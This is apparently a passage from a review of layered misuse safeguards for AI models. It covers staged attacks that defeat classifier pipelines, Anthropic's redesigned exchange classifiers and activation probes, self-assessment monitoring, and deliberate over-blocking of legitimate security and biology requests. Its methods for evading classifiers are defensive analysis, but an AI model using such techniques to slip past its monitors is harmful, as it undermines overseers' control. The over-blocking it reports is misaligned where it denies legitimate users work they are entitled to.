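Several features of the experiment made the attacker's job easier than it would be against a commercial system. The models were small, and the classifiers lacked the large-scale training on synthetic data that Anthropic gave its classifiers. All the requests were in English.

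The output classifier also scored only finished answers. McKenzie and colleagues say their 33% attack wouldn't work against a classifier that scores an answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does, because it would score the harmful content before the model wrote the text meant to mislead it. They don't make the same claim about the 71% attack. But if answers are scored as they are written, users could try to piece together a full answer from the fragments that get through.

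The pipeline had no account bans either. A search like the one behind the 71% result sends a service many harmful requests, most of which fail. The researchers had the developer's approval to run searches on a commercial service, and they say their account would otherwise have been banned. The transferred attack is more worrying because nearly all the searching happens elsewhere, and the target would receive only about 40 attempts per harmful request.

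The 15% allowance for false refusals, on the other hand, favored the defense. At thresholds a company could tolerate, the same classifiers would let more attacks through. This advantage may be smaller than it sounds, though, because some of the harmless requests came from a benchmark of questions that models often refuse by mistake. A pipeline that blocked 15% of the harmless test requests would probably block a smaller share of ordinary traffic. For the same reason, the figure isn't directly comparable with the refusal rates that Anthropic measured on real conversations.

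These limits make 71% a poor estimate for any commercial system, and it's hard to say whether it is too high or too low. The contrast with 0% is more reliable because both figures come from the same pipeline, requests and judge. It shows that a pipeline can stop every standard attack and still fail most of the time against an attack designed for it.

McKenzie and colleagues also found weaknesses in Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 by attacking their layers separately, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed some of them after the researchers reported them. FAR.AI had found less in an earlier test of GPT-5, which took 80 hours over one week, according to OpenAI's published safety documentation. It found several partial weaknesses and one possible way past the monitoring that greatly reduced the quality of the answers, but nothing that got high-quality harmful answers past every layer. The later attack still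 did not fully evade GPT-5's safeguards, because OpenAI's monitoring flagged the conversation after the answer had gone out. That flag could come too late if the user needed only one missing piece of information.

### The recommended repairs

The first recommendation addresses the 71% attack, which relied on knowing which layer had refused. McKenzie and colleagues want every refusal to look the same and take the same time. For example, when a classifier blocks a request, the answering model could write the refusal so that it reads like the model's own refusals. To hide differences in timing, the pipeline could run every layer even after an early one flags the request.

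Making refusals identical seems to take little extra computation if a service blocks few requests, because only those need the extra work. But it would be hard to do perfectly. The researchers point out that attackers have extracted secrets from encryption software by measuring its response times, even though its designers had tried to keep those secrets hidden. If a service shows answers as the model writes them, users can also see when an answer stops halfway, so developers would have to delay answers or accept that some refusals reveal which layer blocked the request. Identical refusals also make it harder for a chemist with a legitimate question to find out what went wrong.

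Hiding which layer refused a request helps much less against an attack prepared on another system. To defend against these attacks, the researchers recommend keeping the classifiers private and making them unlike anything publicly available. A developer could train them on its own data or start from a model it has never released. It should also avoid releasing close relatives of its classifiers or offering them as a separate moderation service, since attackers could practice on either.

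It is still unclear how different the classifiers need to be. The 33% attack carried over from Qwen3 classifiers to Gemma 2 classifiers, which come from a different company and had quite different instructions, so using another model family isn't enough. The study didn't test whether private training data would be enough, or measure the effect of any of its other fixes. Keeping a classifier secret also makes it much harder for outside researchers to study. FAR.AI released its own pipeline so that others could build on it.

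The remaining recommendation is to test the whole pipeline with attacks designed to get past several layers. The main reason is the jump from 0% to 71%. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found that tests of single layers don't reliably predict how the assembled stack performs. Running a list of known attacks on the finished product isn't enough, because the standard attacks in this study were also run against the whole pipeline and didn't expose its weakness.

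FAR.AI's own later work shows how easily this part gets left out. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models in July 2026 with 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques. It counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the 1,000 randomly assembled combinations, 63 were universal for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

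So the test clearly separates strong safeguards from weak ones. But Timm and colleagues excluded every attack that adapts to the target's responses, and they name the search method from STACK as an example. That is reasonable for the cheap minimum standard they wanted. It also means that the clean results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't show how those models would perform against a staged attack. The researchers still recommend defense in depth, including independent input and output filters, and have deferred adaptive attacks to later versions of the standard.

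## Redesigned classifiers and evidence from systems in use

Anthropic published a redesign of its classifiers in January 2026. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old pair, one for requests and one for answers, could miss harm that shows only when the request and the answer are read together. Attacks that exploited this usually made the model's answers worse, but by very different amounts. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 49%, and another cut it to 32%. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably find versions that weakened the model less.

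### One classifier for the whole exchange

An exchange classifier judges an answer together with the request that produced it. It scores the request first, then keeps scoring the request and answer together as the model writes. Anthropic built it by running its existing input classifier on the answer as well. This used 50% more compute than the earlier pair of separate input and output classifiers, because a larger model now read every answer.

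The change also replaced two layers with one. Despite FAR.AI's worry about shared weaknesses, in Anthropic's tests one classifier that processed the whole exchange did at least as well as two that each processed half of it. Paid testers found four universal jailbreaks against the old pair, which they reported took an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

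### A cheap first stage

To bring the cost down, the researchers put a smaller exchange classifier in front of the large one. The small one reads everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. It costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on everything costs 1, the two-stage cascade costs

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43,

and the first stage accounts for 0.33/0.43, or about 77%, of that. The complete system cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. The cascade explains a factor of about 2.3, and newer classifiers and other engineering changes explain the rest.

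With two stacked layers, a harmful exchange has to get past both, but in a cascade it only has to get past the first, because the second never checks what the first lets through. As an invented example, suppose the first stage misses 1% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 5% of those it receives. Almost 6% then get through, compared with 0.05% for two independent stacked layers with the same miss rates.

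The pipeline refuses a request only if both stages flag it, so developers can make the first stage very sensitive without blocking many legitimate users. Anthropic set its first stage to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its internal test data.

### Reading the model's internal states

The final system replaces the small classifier with an activation probe. As a model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

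pₜ = σ(w·aₜ + b).

Here aₜ is the list of activations at token t, w and b are learned, and σ turns the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

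Like the old output classifier, the probe has to score every token, but each training label describes the whole exchange. Suppose a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same harmless paragraph. Ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph toward 50%, because half of the examples containing it are labeled "harmful".

The researchers averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger a block. They also weighted each position in an answer by its odds of harm, p/(1 − p), so a position that the probe scores at 95% counts 361 times as much as one it scores at 5%. The probe can therefore give the shared opening a low score with almost no penalty, but a confident false alarm is penalized heavily. This worked better than the running maximum from the 2025 system.

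Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human testers whose work they had not used for training. Attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time. The probe did better than the small classifier and nearly as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked best, clearly better than combining the small and large classifiers. The likely reason is that the probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's than the small classifier's were. Both separate classifiers are language models that read the same text after similar training, so the same exchanges tend to be hard for both. The comparison illustrates, on a realistic system, how correlation between layers affects the value of adding a second one. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to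 score it, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the large classifier.

Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool, because an attacker can more easily manipulate what a model writes than its internal states. That may be true, but the 7,000 exchanges were a fixed set that nobody had designed to beat a probe. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment on a much smaller model, one probe blocked none of the attack prompts.

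In the final system, the probe checks all traffic and flags about 5.5% of it for the large classifier. The system then averages the two raw scores for each flagged exchange, weighting the probe's at 55% and the large classifier's at 45%, and blocks the exchange if the average is too high. It refused 0.05% of real traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred flagged exchanges.

### Comparing the four systems

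In this table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, with each answer containing at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Costs are relative to the old pair of classifiers.

| System | Cost | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
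| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the most reliable result, and it agrees with the other figures. If the cascade's 27.8 is 0.43 of the computing needed to run the large classifier on everything, then running it on everything would take about 64, and 5.5% of 64 is 3.5. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers.

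The robustness figures are much less certain because the counts are small. When testers find one weakness, the 95% Poisson interval for the expected number in a test of that size runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Testers would find one or none only 2.5% of the time if the expected number were 5.6, and at least one only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.03. Over 198,000 queries, the upper end is 0.028 weaknesses per thousand queries, which is worse than the old system's measured rate. At the old rate, testers would have found 3.7 weaknesses on average in that many queries, and they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time.

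Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious weaknesses in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old pair of classifiers. If all four systems were equally robust, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance a little under 5% of the time. This is fair evidence that reading whole exchanges helps, but there is very little evidence about which of the three newer systems is the most robust.

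Even this assumes that the tests were comparable, and they weren't quite. The old pair guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the last guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the last two tests, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers the old questions and grading rubrics to practice on, raised the top reward to $35,000, and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. The practice material should help attackers, but the lower pay might have led them to report fewer partial attacks, which also count as serious weaknesses here. Anthropic also stopped charging queries against testers' credits. If testers therefore sent more casual queries, the rate per thousand queries would fall without any improvement in the classifiers.

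Bounty testers found no universal jailbreak for either of the last two systems. But Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The testers' failure to find one for the final system in about 1,736 hours is therefore limited evidence that none exists.

The final system refused 0.05% of requests, which is about a third less than the old design's 0.073% in a like-for-like comparison from Anthropic's table. Anthropic describes the drop as 87% because it uses the 0.38% of 2025 as the baseline. The table also shows that the two systems in between refused less than the final one. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the classifiers silently on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, and the figure includes any requests that deserved refusal.

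It is hard to tell whether STACK influenced the redesign. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI and the British and American government testers for red teaming versions of the system, but they don't cite the STACK study or report a staged attack on the final version. Parts of the design fit the study's advice. An outsider can't easily copy a probe that reads a private model's activations, which should make it harder to prepare an attack on a substitute system. Cunningham and colleagues don't discuss making refusals look alike.

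### Watching accounts as well as exchanges

A classifier that blocks must decide immediately, from a single conversation, whereas later monitoring can take more time and flag weaker signs of misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) described a monitoring layer that Anthropic had used since June. After each answer, the system adds a hidden instruction for Claude to assess the conversation. Claude records whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently it needs human review, whether Claude refused, and a one-sentence reason. The assessment reuses intermediate results already held in memory for the conversation, so it needs little extra computing. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 put the increase at under 2% in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026).

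On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any misuse that both missed.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, the system would correctly flag 78 out of 100,000 conversations and wrongly flag 999, so only about 7% of its flags would be right. Grouping flags by account helps a lot. If false flags were independent, an ordinary account with 20 conversations a day would collect five or more of them only about one day in 700,000. An account with ten harmful conversations would collect at least five flags 99% of the time. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several serious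 flags to its safety team.

False flags aren't independent, because someone who tests networks for a living will trigger them day after day. A person still has to review the account before anyone bans it.

According to the same report, self-assessment worked poorly when used to block attacks in real time. It cut their success rate only from 79% to 54%, because attackers could see what had triggered it and try again. When it monitors silently, attackers get no such feedback. Anthropic used it this way to find a group automating investment scams and one customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse.

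O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that the model that has just answered is a poor judge, since a prompt that got it to help with misuse may also keep it from reporting that misuse. This is a fair worry and another case of correlated misses. The correlation can't be complete, though, because self-assessment found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. O'Shei expects companies to keep an independent check alongside self-assessment, which seems right.

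Monitoring has gaps where a company doesn't keep its customers' conversations. In *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, Kovacs (2026) reported in November on a tool for such customers, then in public beta. The tool looks for misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud. A classifier that judges one exchange at a time can't be expected to catch someone who splits a harmful project into requests that each look harmless.

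Layers can also be missing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Constantin (2026) reported that Anthropic had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months with its bioweapon classifiers off. During that time, contractors did not need a jailbreak to get past this layer. Cunningham and colleagues had already warned that infrastructure bugs can work as well as jailbreaks.

Evidence from actual misuse is encouraging but limited. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers notable operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of people trying to copy a model's abilities, none involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may explain this, but Fable was available for only part of the period, attackers may have preferred models with looser filters, and the company can report only what it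 detected.

### The cost to legitimate users

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from classifiers for weapons of mass destruction, a subject few people ask about. Computer security is much harder, because defenders and attackers do many of the same things. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and counts refusing a legitimate request as a failure.

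Claude Fable 5 often fails by that standard, and this is deliberate. In its account of the model's cyber safeguards, Anthropic lists penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a client's systems), bug bounties and exploit development as part of security professionals' daily work. Anthropic blocks these uses anyway until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. It also blocks a large fraction of lower-risk requests as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

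Anthropic reasons that the classifier has no information about who is asking or whether they have permission. That is true, and it suggests that verifying users would help defenders more than further tuning the classifier. A blocked attacker can also switch to another model. On 1,849 cyber misuse prompts, Oathout and colleagues found that the leading open-weight model gave a harmful response 44% of the time, while the two best closed models stayed under 1%. For tasks that an open model does well enough, a strict filter on a closed model mostly inconveniences defenders. The filter is much easier to justify when the closed model can do something that no open model can.

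Biologists were affected more at first. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reported that even "What is protein?" triggered the switch, though Fable 5 later answered it normally. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5's score on graduate-level science questions fell from 93% to 56% when testers counted the filters' refusals as wrong answers. Users would notice a smaller drop, since the less capable model can answer many of the blocked questions.

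Anthropic has since loosened its filters to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code at every access level. But it also widened the safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking.

### Holding back new models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

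The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, announced in the same essay. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the training delay.

In this passage, Amodei doesn't say what the standard is or how far the classifiers fell short, so outsiders can't check the decision against figures like those in the table. A miss rate that is tolerable for one model may be too high for a stronger one, because each harmful answer that gets through can do more damage. So the shortfall doesn't necessarily mean that the classifiers had got worse, or that they were failing on the models already in use. Anthropic could have widened the safety margin again, as it did for Fable 5.1, but legitimate users would have had more requests refused.
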